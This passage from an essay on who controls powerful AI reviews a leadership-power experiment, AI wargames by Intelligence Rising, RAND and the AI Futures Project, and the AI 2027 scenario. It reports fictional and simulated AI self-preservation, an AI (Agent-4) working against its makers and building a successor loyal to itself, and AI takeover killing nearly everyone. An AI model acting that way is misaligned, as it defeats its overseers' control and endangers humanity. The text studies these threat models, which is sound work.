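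In the first study, with 478 participants, the researchers varied how many followers and how much discretion each leader had. More of either made leaders more likely to take the selfish option. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on. Selfish choices were most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though this result needs more replication than the rest.

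The finding about honesty is the most worrying, because it fits Brockman and Sutskever's fear that Musk's intentions would change. The experiment also resembles a decisive advantage in one important way, which is that nobody can punish the leader.

In other ways the experiment differs greatly from a lab. The leaders were playing for modest sums among people they would probably never have to face, and more followers may simply have meant more money to take. The choice was also plainly selfish, whereas Amodei or Altman would be more likely to face one that looked generous, such as keeping control of a model to cure diseases. The experiment can't show whether power makes people worse at judging that kind of choice, but it gives some reason to distrust a leader's confidence that power wouldn't worsen their judgment.

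### What players do in simulations

Several groups have run games in which people act out the arrival of very powerful AI. These games at least involve the right technology, but players know that their choices have no real consequences.

The longest-running simulation is Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018. Teams play AI developers and governments, such as those of the United States and China, all trying to build transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over about four years.

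RAND's games focus instead on government decisions. In the games *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes, players act as members of the National Security Council, respond to a crisis in two turns, and recommend what the president should do. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. Each run takes two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

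The AI Futures Project's games give players a wider range of roles. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which a dozen players took roles including a president, a chief of staff and, for one man, the whole AI safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the account, played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Dice rolls determined the AI's values, which put self-preservation ahead of humanity's interests.

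| Series | Games | Who decides for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Players |
| RAND | 52 | Mostly the script, as players act for the US government |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027*, and more since | Players |

In Intelligence Rising, players often raced, which the facilitators found destabilising. Governments and companies struggled to reconcile their interests. Players made international agreements but then put them under strain. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

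This fits the rest of the evidence reasonably well, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report facilitators' observations, not a controlled comparison. The game's designers also decided how fast AI improves and what each team can do. Teams told they are in a race may well race because the game seems to call for it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", a RAND scenario that resembles the moment when a lab tells the government what it has. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

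The players wanted to know whether the company's claim was true and how long any lead would last. They often favoured investing capital and relaxing energy rules to help American labs, and found ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

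Officials who fear China may respond to news of a breakthrough by giving the lab money and data, which would increase its advantage. Someone who runs a lab might find this reassuring, but the company in this scenario had come forward and asked for help. The game can't show whether a real company would do that, or how officials would treat one they caught hiding a model.

Officials may also find it hard to restrain a lab they have helped. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional model whose developer had public backing and government money. When criminals began using the model for cyberattacks, the government could not act against the developer without admitting that its own oversight had failed. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the players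 lost their leverage.

In four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted to be able to analyse AI models quickly. Many players noted that the people who could do this mostly worked in the private sector, so the government might have to ask the labs for help.

The AI Futures Project's games come closest to testing what people do inside a lab. In one game, the players at an American lab fought over control of it. Power over the lab depended on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work. The models obeyed the system prompt unless it conflicted with general principles such as human rights, so whoever wrote it commanded a large workforce. The lab had about 20% of the world's AI systems at the start of the game and slightly more than half at one point.

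The outcome of these games depends heavily on the players' assumptions. When they assumed that the American government was unusually cautious and competent, it led an agreement to pause and the humans won easily. When they instead assumed that China had those qualities, and had the American labs behave as they expected real labs to behave, the AIs won easily. A player's portrayal of Sam Altman is evidence of how that player expects him to behave, not of how he would behave.

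### The struggle for control in *AI 2027*

The best-known product of these games is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that draws on about 25 of them, along with trend extrapolation and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that pulls ahead of its rivals by using AI to do AI research. The scenario is a detailed guess, and its events are not evidence of what real leaders would do, but it shows how control might shift in small steps without anyone choosing to transfer it.

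In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the AI company OpenBrain keeps its best model private but tells the White House about it, mainly because only the executive branch could stop the company, and it might find out anyway. In February 2027 a staffer gives the president options ranging from doing nothing to full nationalisation. Advisers from the technology industry warn him against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security.

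China then steals the model. Soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team, and the lab's staff soon need security clearances. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they might leak. By August the government has a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The government now has considerable influence over the lab, but it has also become committed to the lab's success.

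The two endings split in October, after the press learns that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. Instead, it sets up a committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only about two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and both the company and the government come to rely on the successor's advice. By the time the successor kills nearly everyone in 2030, it no longer matters whether the company or the government was formally in charge.

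In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes the other way. According to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, using its competitors' computers and help from outside researchers. These models obey the committee, so it ends up with more power than any government has ever had. The committee includes both executives and officials, whose conflicting interests help keep any one of them from taking over. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is still too much power for so few people, but better than leaving it to a single chief executive or president.

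Both endings assume that one American company is far enough ahead for its decisions to determine the outcome. The AI Futures Project dropped that assumption in its 2026 scenario because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by then. In that scenario, OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong rivals only a month behind it, so no single committee could decide for all of them.
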